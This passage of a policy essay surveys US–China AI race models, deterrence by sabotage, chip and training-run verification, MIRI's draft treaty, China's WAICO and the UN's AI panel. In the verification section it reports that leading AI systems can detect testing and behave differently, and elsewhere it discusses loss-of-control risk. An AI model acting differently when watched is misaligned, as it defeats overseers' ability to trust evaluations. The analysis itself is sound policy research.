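The main objection to the model is that it gives the whole prize to whoever finishes first. If a rival can match a new system within months, as Chinese developers have tended to do, finishing first is worth less and teams have less reason to cut corners. The teams in the model also choose only once and cannot bargain, which rules out an agreement from the start.

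*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes some of these assumptions. Its model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, which either pause or race. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts, and a catastrophe can be much worse than defeat. Both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear defeat more. Between these extremes there may be an assurance game, in which each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause. In another case, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

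Whether racing is the better choice depends partly on how bad a catastrophe would be and how much the loser still gains. In a simplified case, a state is sure to win if it races and sure to lose to a careful rival if it pauses. Suppose that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, count a safe victory as 1, and let *C* be the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. Racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C* on average. If the loser gets nothing, racing is the better choice as long as *C* is below about 5.7. If the loser still gets 0.3, perhaps because it shares in new medicines and economic growth, racing is better only while *C* is below about 3.7.

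Restraint is therefore easier when winning brings a smaller advantage. In the full model it is also easier when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible, and hardest when the two states are nearly level. The last result is discouraging because Chinese AI models follow American ones closely. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs that fear of catastrophe is growing, including a poll in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe. But they concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present. Polls are also weak evidence of how a president would weigh a possible catastrophe against a likely defeat.

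### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans argue that their country should race because the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The case for racing assumes that governments understand what is at stake and act mainly to survive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants these assumptions and argues that they make a race self-defeating.

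They begin with the danger of war. If an American system could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the system was ready. The United States might escape this danger if China did not understand the stakes, but then China would not be racing and the United States would have no rival to beat. The United States might hide the project, but its energy use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off attacking because it expected to win, but it would expect that only if the race were so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

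The same assumptions imply a higher risk of losing control of AI. A system that could overpower any army could also overpower the state that built it. Such a system would probably bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities improved very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Sudden improvement would leave developers little time to find new ways of controlling it.

Even a controlled system would threaten the American constitution, because the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the country that it gave the United States over China. A race to protect democracy from a foreign dictatorship could therefore help someone establish a dictatorship in the United States.

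Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the other side will hold back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for restraint and 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for racing. Restraint is better if *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. The threshold was 50 percent in the earlier example of an assurance game, which had milder payoffs. If a race is as dangerous as Katzke and Futerman believe, even rather poor verification could give each state enough confidence to hold back.

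These payoffs express their conclusion but cannot prove it. A government that expected a large but not decisive advantage could want to race without accepting that it was risking war. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a cautious government would go ahead. Suppose Washington saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20 percent chance that China would build one if the United States did not. If it considered Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it would build. An agreement could change that decision only by greatly reducing the 20 percent chance, so its effect would depend heavily on whether Washington believed Beijing's promise.

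In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also oppose racing but are less sure that it would lead to a preventive war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A strike might fail to stop the other side's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over an apparently harmless data centre. But they think leaders might take the risk if a rival's AI had visibly begun to improve itself very quickly. A race would also increase tension over Taiwan and its chip factories.

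### The case for an American lead

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for an American lead in AI. He feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. He also argued that a healthy lead would improve safety, because the United States could give up part of it at the critical moment and use the time to bring its systems under control. In his view, Washington could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

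The race model gives this some support. When capabilities are public, a leader with a bigger lead takes more precautions. In the model, it does so because it wants to avoid a disaster and knows it has time to delay. A real government might instead use its lead to get further ahead. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing global dominance in AI, while showing little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would pursue the goals its makers intended. They also doubt that China would stand by while the United States gained the power to dictate terms.

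A country that is six months ahead can pause for at most six months before its rival catches up, and nobody knows whether that would be long enough to solve the problem. Spies could shorten that lead by stealing a model's weights. The United States would also have to keep its lead until the critical moment and recognise that moment when it came.

Two recent RAND papers propose resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, reject an all-out race and draw on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that could ride out a rival's breakthrough would have less to fear from coming second. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that a country's gain from AI depends on how much remains after losses from accidents and misuse. In terms of the Roussel model,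 resilience reduces the winner's advantage, which makes restraint more attractive. A government can also start building resilience alone, but resilience offers little protection against a system that no country can control.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of restraint that does not depend on trust. They expect a state to sabotage any rival AI project that seems to be heading for dominance. The sabotage could start with covert operations that spoil training runs and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that discourages nuclear attack. If the threat works, neither side gains from a bid for dominance, and both slow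 down.

Its critics doubt that the threat would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could carry it out effectively without nuclear weapons. A threat to start a nuclear war over a training run is hard to believe, especially if the attacker is unsure what the run will produce.

Timing is another difficulty. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an unmistakable attack. Sabotage has to come before a project succeeds, so each government must know how close its rival is to success. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that judging this is harder than the proposal assumes. A government that overestimated its rival's progress might attack a harmless project, and one that underestimated it would act too late.

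*Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, is more favorable to deterrence because it would slow both countries, whereas a race would speed them up. But the paper predicts that sabotage would only delay progress. It also warns that developers may learn to protect their projects from cyberattack. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, and a dispute over AI could turn directly into a war.

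A government that could see enough of a rival's programme to know when to sabotage it could probably also see enough to check whether the rival was keeping a promise to stop. Relying on such a promise would carry much less risk of war than sabotage.

### How talk of a race weakens rules

Beliefs about a race affect policy even if they are wrong. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines the "Regulation Sacrifice", his name for the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win. The idea rests on the assumptions that a lead gained through speed will last, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that being ahead without rules makes a country safer. Abiri, a law professor in China, disputes all three. He argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to last, and that deregulation leaves every country more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems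 that nobody can control.

The idea of an AI race gives opponents of domestic regulation a patriotic argument. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law. Abiri finds that Washington has also pressed its allies to deregulate, and that competition has reduced international coordination to non-binding declarations. Each government can then cite the other's lack of rules as a reason to have none itself.

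Some of his evidence does not fully support his conclusion. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, but a small difference in test scores may represent many months of work. Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI. Neither problem affects his point that governments imitate each other's deregulation.

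Whether China is in the race at all is disputed. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who traces the claim that China is racing almost entirely to people and organisations linked to the United States. In 2025, however, Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. A company's ambitions are not government policy, but American officials cannot be expected to ignore them. Even if Beijing is not racing yet, American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

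### What inspectors could check

An agreement between such rivals would need checks that catch violations without exposing too many other secrets. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in arms control. Katzke and Futerman think such checks would be easier for a superintelligence project than for AI in general. With current methods, such a project would need huge data centres, which foreign satellites can already see. A state could also keep its military computing in other buildings, so that inspectors would learn little about its armed forces.

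*Chips* are the natural starting point. Belfield proposes counting them by giving each one a unique number and entering it in a registry. The registry would record each chip's owners from the factory onward, and auditors would visit at random to confirm that the chip was still there. If a company had secretly moved 1 percent of its registered chips, auditors who checked 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it had moved only 0.1 percent, the chance would be about 26 percent.

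None of this requires new science, and chip makers could start numbering and recording new chips fairly soon. Existing chips are the weak point, because a random audit can reveal that a registered chip is missing but can't detect one that was never registered. Chips already smuggled into China would leave a large gap in the registry's initial record of Chinese holdings.

*Large data centres* are easier to find because satellites can photograph them and their electricity use is hard to hide. Belfield calculates that the largest training run possible by 2030 could need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Governments can already monitor buildings of this size. But a photograph does not show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to run existing ones for customers.

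Training runs are therefore harder to check than buildings. Data centres could send auditors anonymous reports of how much computing each customer used. Belfield also describes a test of these reports in which an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only that the chip is in use, which protects the company's secrets.

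More precise checks would rely on devices built into the chips to record or limit what the chips do. Engineers have not yet made these devices resistant to tampering by a well-funded government that has physical possession of the chips. Until they do, inspectors would probably need to be on site, which American companies and the Chinese government would both find hard to accept.

*Tests of finished models* are the most developed method. The British and American institutes have tested Chinese models whose weights were public. Testing secret models would require the developer's cooperation, and perhaps access to the weights, which developers guard closely. In 2024 Belfield found that no company's security was yet likely to stop organised criminals, let alone a foreign state, from stealing its weights. Each additional person with access increases the risk of theft.

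The results may also be misleading. According to Rendall and colleagues, leading AI systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. An inspector would also need to confirm that a company was using the same model it had submitted for testing.

Developers might evade many of these checks by spreading a training run across small sites that satellites could not detect. Better algorithms are a deeper problem. They reduce the number of chips needed for the same result, so a limit on computing power that prevents a dangerous model this year may not prevent one a few years later.

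### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely. People could keep using existing AI.

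The United States and China would lead as the first members of an executive council, which could later admit other states with significant power over AI. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and checks. Scher and colleagues want few members because a small council can change the rules quickly. They reason that an American pause alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries that bound nobody else might last a couple of years.

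The treaty would then ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a hundredth of the usual 10²⁶ threshold for extra scrutiny. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system would need, and because the same amount of computing will produce more capable models in the future.

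To enforce the limits, member states would search for existing AI chips using intelligence agencies, sales records, electricity data and whistleblowers. They would also track every new chip. Anyone who owned more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these chips. The United States and China could also verify each other's compliance by their own means, so neither would have to rely on the technical body.

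A rough calculation helps explain the limit of 16 chips. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore carry out a run that was supposed to need approval, but it would take years to reach the level that is banned outright.

Suppose that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by two thirds each year. After three years, the same 16 chips could do in less than two months what would have taken them four years at the start. The treaty would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would enforce this ban by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers.

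Finally, the treaty would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Outsiders would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, and could face sanctions and visa bans. If an outsider still pursued superintelligence, members would disrupt its project. This is again a threat of sabotage, and it would be more believable with the two strongest states acting together against a weaker one, although attacking a nuclear-armed outsider would be no safer.

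Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and the controls would create some risk of authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable. They also admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign.

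Critics of a moratorium mostly argue that it would help the other side. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made this argument against an earlier public call to prohibit superintelligence, warning that a halt by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. MIRI's draft would address this objection by binding both countries, but only to the extent that compliance can be verified. Rendall and colleagues doubt that restrictions can last, because better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on ordinary hardware eventually.

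Even supporters of an agreement disagree about enforcement. Katzke and Futerman expect that states would have little reason to cheat if they understood the danger, so the treaty might not need a military threat behind it. That may be true of the two leading states, but a weaker country with less to lose might see the pause as its chance to catch up. The treaty's members would then face the same problem with an outsider that the frontrunner faces with the laggard in the Roussel model.

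The ban on research looks like the weakest part of the draft. Inspectors can count chips, but they would struggle to detect a researcher developing a better algorithm on paper, and much of the work that makes AI more efficient also serves harmless purposes. Interviews might work in a few large laboratories whose staff know one another's projects, but less well in a country where researchers could go to prison for speaking to foreign inspectors. Without the ban, however, the limits on computing power would become less effective every year as algorithms improved.

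### Technical cooperation that rivals could risk

Ben Bucknall and colleagues (2025) ask what technical safety work geopolitical rivals could share without harming themselves. They consider whether a project would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side a chance to do damage. They find that research on verification methods and shared safety protocols may be suitable.

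Rendall and colleagues go further and propose sharing methods of keeping AI systems under control, because neither country gains if the other loses control of a superintelligence. One country could even do this alone by publishing what it finds. They cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army or a secret police force, whereas a lock on a warhead does not make the warhead more powerful.

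Cooperation of this kind would leave both countries free to race. It asks much less of them than MIRI's draft, so they could start on it while they still distrust each other. Research on verification would also help with a later treaty, since neither government is likely to sign a limit on training before its own engineers believe they could catch the other side cheating. Belfield's plan includes trial inspections of data centres before any permanent system. American and Chinese engineers could hold such a trial on chips running an old public model, with each team trying to hide a training run from the other. That way, neither country would have to show the other a system it was still using.

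## American withdrawal and Chinese institution-building, 2025–2026

MIRI's draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a new world body. In 2025 and 2026, the Trump administration refused to sign an international statement on AI, withdrew from dozens of existing bodies and rejected global AI rules, while China founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai. Both countries kept their power over the technology, but the United States became less willing to lead through institutions open to all countries. Analysts disagree about whether China will take over that role and how much it would commit to doing so.

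### Washington turns down global rules

The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 was the third in a series Britain began at Bletchley Park. About 60 countries, including China, signed its closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President J. D. Vance told the meeting that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned European governments against tight regulation of American companies.

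The American refusal to sign the Paris statement did little practical harm, because the statement was not binding and dealt less with catastrophic risks than the Bletchley Declaration had. Britain, which still supported work on AI safety, complained that the text was vague about global governance and weak on national security. But the United States and China had both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and of the two, only China signed the Paris statement.

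On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan. One of its three parts, on diplomacy and security, proposed offering friendly countries a complete package of American chips, models, software, applications and standards so that they would not buy from a rival. An executive order issued the same day invited groups of companies to propose such packages and promised government help with financing. The plan also said that the United Nations, the OECD and other bodies had produced burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, some of them influenced by Chinese companies, and it told American officials to resist such proposals.

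Exporting technology is structural leadership in Oran Young's sense. It gives buyers useful systems but no say in how American companies develop them. The administration kept one concern from the earlier summits when it asked CAISI, the government's testing centre, to examine frontier models for national security risks. But it treated this as the US government's job and did not propose shared rules.

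On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the UN system. The climate convention was the best known. Few of the others had much to do with AI, but one was the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps poorer countries protect their networks. The United States stayed in the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency where governments negotiate technical standards and China is very active. The administration was apparently more willing to leave bodies that help other countries than bodies where its absence would let China write the standards.

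At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump rejected global rules for AI. His host, Xi Jinping, had spent much of the previous year promoting a new AI organisation.

The historian Robert Kagan expects the wider American retreat to last. Interviewed by Czin and Hass (2026) in *Will China replace America on the world stage?*, a Brookings podcast, he argued that American enthusiasm for leading the world has always risen and fallen. In his view, worry about Russia and China had begun to revive it, but Trump broke the pattern because he opposes the liberal order itself. Kagan thinks isolationists in both parties will prevent a quick recovery after the 2028 election.

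Kagan has defended American primacy for decades, so he may be inclined to see its loss as a rupture. A new president could reverse course more easily on AI than on defence spending or tariffs, for example by signing a summit statement in the first week. Other governments would still have to guess whether the United States would stand by the statement after the following election.

### The organisation in Shanghai

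Three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its 13 points are based on principles that include development, safety, open cooperation and respect for sovereignty. Li also announced a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a global intergovernmental organization for AI cooperation on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August, the Chinese foreign minister counted 38 founding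 members.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes AI cooperation and global AI governance. Its main functions are harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source AI, according to a notice from RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities (*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026). WAICO deals only with civilian uses, so it cannot take up several of the dangers that most concern the United States and China, such as AI in nuclear command or in military hacking.

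The Russian foreign ministry published the agreement, and Anna Sytnik (2026) describes its rules in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column for the newspaper Kommersant. Any state may join. Each member has one vote in the council, which tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority. If all 38 founders voted, 26 of them could outvote China.

Formal equality may matter less than who prepares the decisions. WAICO's only permanent organs, the council and a secretariat, will both be based in Shanghai. The agreement requires regional balance in choosing staff and council chairs but sets no fixed rotation. Members are supposed to harmonise technical standards, but the agreement creates no permanent panel of independent scientists. It leaves disputes to consultation, without binding arbitration.

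China could gain further influence through funding. Members pay annual dues, and the council can accept voluntary contributions from governments, companies and individuals. Sytnik points out that the agreement doesn't limit the share of funding one donor may provide or require a public register of donations. A secretariat that depended on Chinese money would probably hesitate to criticise a Chinese company, however the votes were distributed.

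In late 2026 the organisation still existed mainly on paper. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify it and was still working to get the organisation running, according to *外交部* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from the Russian site Klerk, gives 26 November as the day the agreement takes effect. It gives the same date for the Russian decree, however, so Klerk may have confused the two.

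### Is there a gap for it to fill?

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the planned organisation with 14 other AI bodies and documents a month before the signing. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They recorded who may join each body and how much weight its founding text gives to various principles, scoring each principle 0, 0.5 or 1. They then combined the scores:

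orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the UN's new AI dialogue and scientific panel scored 0, and the EU's AI Act scored −2. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to admit any state, apply no test of political values and build its agenda around development.

The formula makes this position look more distinctive than it is. Three principles raise the score and only two lower it, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1 and appear to favour development over safety. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which is open to all countries, scores exactly +1. China's 2023 initiative, the only other entry that Guey and colleagues place in WAICO's corner of the map, scores +1.5. The half-point difference comes from one judgement about one principle, and the researchers did not test whether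 a second reader would have agreed.

The other finding is firmer. None of the eight Western-led bodies and documents in the sample makes the gap between rich and poor countries a central concern, and six got the lowest possible score on it. Many governments want this gap addressed, and China is offering to do so while Western-led groups have mostly neglected it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the launch, said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI.

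Guey and colleagues also predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, that it would set no political conditions for membership, and that its members would rarely belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded in 2020 by mostly rich democracies. The first two predictions have held, and the third mostly has, although Brazil belongs to both groups. These were fairly safe predictions, because China had been recruiting in the developing world for a year. WAICO's membership shows which countries find its offer attractive, but not whether it will do much for them.

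### Open-weight models as foreign policy

China's most useful contribution to other countries so far has been its companies' open-weight AI models. A government or university abroad can further train a model from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI in a local language without asking permission and usually without paying a licence fee. It does not have to send its citizens' data to a foreign company, and no foreign government can switch the model off. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions had used American models.

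Such gifts create influence slowly. Engineers learn to work with a particular family of models and write software around it, which makes the same company's next version the easy choice. The models also carry Chinese censorship on subjects such as Taiwan, although skilled users can train much of it out. A government that relies on a Chinese model has some reason to support technical standards that suit that model. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, in The Business Times, argues that WAICO could similarly shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority.

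The American approach gives the United States more control than China gets from releasing open models. Washington can stop chip deliveries, and an American company can close a customer's account, but nobody can take back published weights. China has little choice but to rely on open models, because Huawei produces few advanced chips. Models cost almost nothing to copy, but recipients still need chips to run them, often from Nvidia, so a country can easily use Chinese models on American hardware.

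Chinese companies publish weights mainly to win users and reputation against better-known American rivals, and some keep their best models private. The government encourages the practice and claims it as evidence of generosity, but calling it diplomacy gives Beijing too much credit. The American plan of 2025 urged American developers to publish open models too, on the grounds that these could become standards around the world.

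An open model is close to a public good, but anyone can remove its safeguards. A body set up to support open-source AI and satisfy countries that want free access would find it very hard to recommend against releasing a dangerous model.

### Will China pay to lead?

Xinhua presents WAICO as proof that China is providing the leadership others want. If China were filling the gap left by the United States, one would expect it to attract countries beyond its usual partners, commit substantial money and eventually accept rules that also limited its own developers.

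The membership gives this reading limited support. Thirty-eight founders in a month is a respectable number, and Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are important countries with ties to both sides. But no member of the G7 or the European Union has signed, and neither has India, which wants to speak for developing countries itself. Only seven of the 11 members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, had joined by autumn. Sytnik notes that BRICS welcomed the Shanghai conference in its September 2026 declaration but did not mention the new organisation.

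The money China has committed so far is modest for an economy of its size. In July Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, as well as cooperation with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League and the African Union, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Shared equally among the 134 members of the G77, the developing countries' group at the UN, the places would come to about 37 each. China also promised a weather-warning system called MAZU to 30 countries. These offers are still useful, and a flood warning can save many lives.

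This is what sceptics would expect. In *China Goes Global* (2013), the political scientist David Shambaugh called China a "partial power", present almost everywhere but with little influence over what others do, and reluctant to bear the costs of solving common problems. More recent evidence supports this view. After Trump announced that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, China promised it $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year. The United States had been giving about $640 million a year.

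The Brookings discussion adds a case in which China had its own interests at stake. During the Iran war of 2026, the United States could no longer guarantee shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and Asian economies depend on the oil and gas that pass through it. China did not step in, and Kagan said it had no pressing need to because its own oil was still getting out. Ryan Hass, one of the hosts, added that Xi wants calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027 and that Chinese leaders are convinced the United States is in steady decline, which would mean they lose little by waiting.

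The Gulf is an imperfect guide to AI because protecting ships there would require warships, bases and a readiness to fight, while China could lead on AI training and standards with a few hundred million dollars and a competent secretariat. Kagan himself doubted that China would remain restrained if American withdrawal began to threaten its oil supply. A serious AI accident could likewise make China less willing to hold back.

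The sceptics rightly distinguish between leading by offering help and leading by accepting limits. They would predict that China will supply training, models and meeting rooms but avoid limits on its own companies. Through November 2026 this prediction had held up better than the first. Xi told the Shanghai conference that humans must keep AI under control, and China regulates AI strictly at home, but neither the founding agreement nor the July offers require a Chinese developer to hold back a model. However, the agreement is only a few months old, and most international organisations start with easy tasks.

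### Deals between two powers

A third reading is that neither government cares much about general rules any more, and both would rather deal directly with each other. The American economist Fred Bergsten proposed in 2005 that the two countries manage the world economy together as a "G2", and Beijing rejected the idea when it became popular in 2009. Trump revived the term just before he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, writing online that "the G2 will be convening shortly". The two leaders traded lower American tariffs for a pause in new Chinese restrictions on rare earths.

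Trump then flew home, while Xi travelled on to the APEC summit in nearby Gyeongju, where he promoted the planned WAICO. When journalists asked about the G2, the Chinese foreign ministry answered that China supported a multipolar world and true multilateralism. Beijing has good reason to avoid the label, because although it enjoys being treated as an equal in Washington, it could hardly claim to represent developing countries while running world affairs jointly with the United States.

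This reading predicts American behavior most accurately. It predicts that Washington would make narrow deals with Beijing but refuse anything wider, and in 2026 Washington agreed with China on an AI incident channel in September and rejected global rules in November. It also predicts that such deals would remain vulnerable to the next dispute, which the American rule on rented chips soon confirmed.

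It fits China less well. Beijing ratified the WAICO agreement while it was negotiating with Washington, so it appears to want both bilateral talks and the support of other countries. Speaking for dozens of them may also give it more weight in those talks. Sytnik wonders whether China will end up using WAICO as leverage with the United States. In that case, members that joined for training and technology would have helped China negotiate a deal about something else.

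The term "G2" overstates the partnership, even on the American side. Alongside its deals with Beijing, Washington is building a rival bloc called Pax Silica, an alliance of countries in the AI supply chain. Kazakhstan joined it in June 2026 and became a founder of WAICO in July, when President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership at the opening ceremony. The WAICO agreement does not forbid membership in both, but according to Sytnik, Washington has drafted a warning that Pax Silica members could lose their place if they also join the Chinese system. Singapore, also a Pax Silica member, was still considering its invitation to Shanghai. If Washington carries out the threat, countries that could have passed proposals between the two groups will have to choose one.

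## Coordination led by the United Nations, the European Union and middle powers, 2023–2026

Governments that do not want to choose between an American bloc and a Chinese one have tried several other ways of governing AI since 2023. They created a scientific panel and an annual conference at the United Nations, held a series of summits and linked their national testing institutes. The European Union passed a law that binds foreign developers, and in September 2026 a group of middle powers called for mandatory testing. None of these efforts relied on joint leadership by Washington and Beijing, though one or both governments took part in most of them at some point.

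### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus on 26 August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They write an annual review of existing research, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The dialogue is an annual conference of up to two days for governments, companies and researchers. Both bodies are limited to non-military AI and have no power to bind governments.

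The panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews research for the climate negotiations. Governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, but the resolution gives them no such power over the AI panel. Its experts can therefore write more freely, although governments may find it easier to ignore conclusions they did not approve.

The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025 but turned against the panel six months later. On 12 February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the 40 proposed members and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. America's allies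 in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia, Newsday reported. The United States could not stop the UN from starting a panel that nearly every other country wanted, at least while the panel had no power over American companies.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented its preliminary report. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel found that the length of software task AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the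 agents lagged behind. The panel also warned that by the time the evidence on a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. But the co-chairs made no policy recommendations, because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

The Dialogue's two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of it. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, the gap between countries that have the technology and those that do not, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for countries to work together. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are not on the list.

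American reluctance only partly explains this. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many UN members worry more about being left without advanced AI than about the harm it might do, and a forum that gives each of them an equal voice will reflect that.

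The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be a harder test because its chairs must negotiate "common understandings" among governments. The General Assembly may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Preparations have begun badly. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the two bodies by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). China, India and Brazil voted for it, the Russian regional site 72News reported. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies, and the EU objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN review before the real discussions had started.

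The Europeans, who had defended the panel against Washington in February, voted with Washington nine months later. Russia's sponsorship, with co-sponsors including Belarus and North Korea, probably explains part of the change. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The vote is therefore weak evidence that these countries have given up on the UN, but it shows how easily disputes over other issues can split the majority that created the panel.

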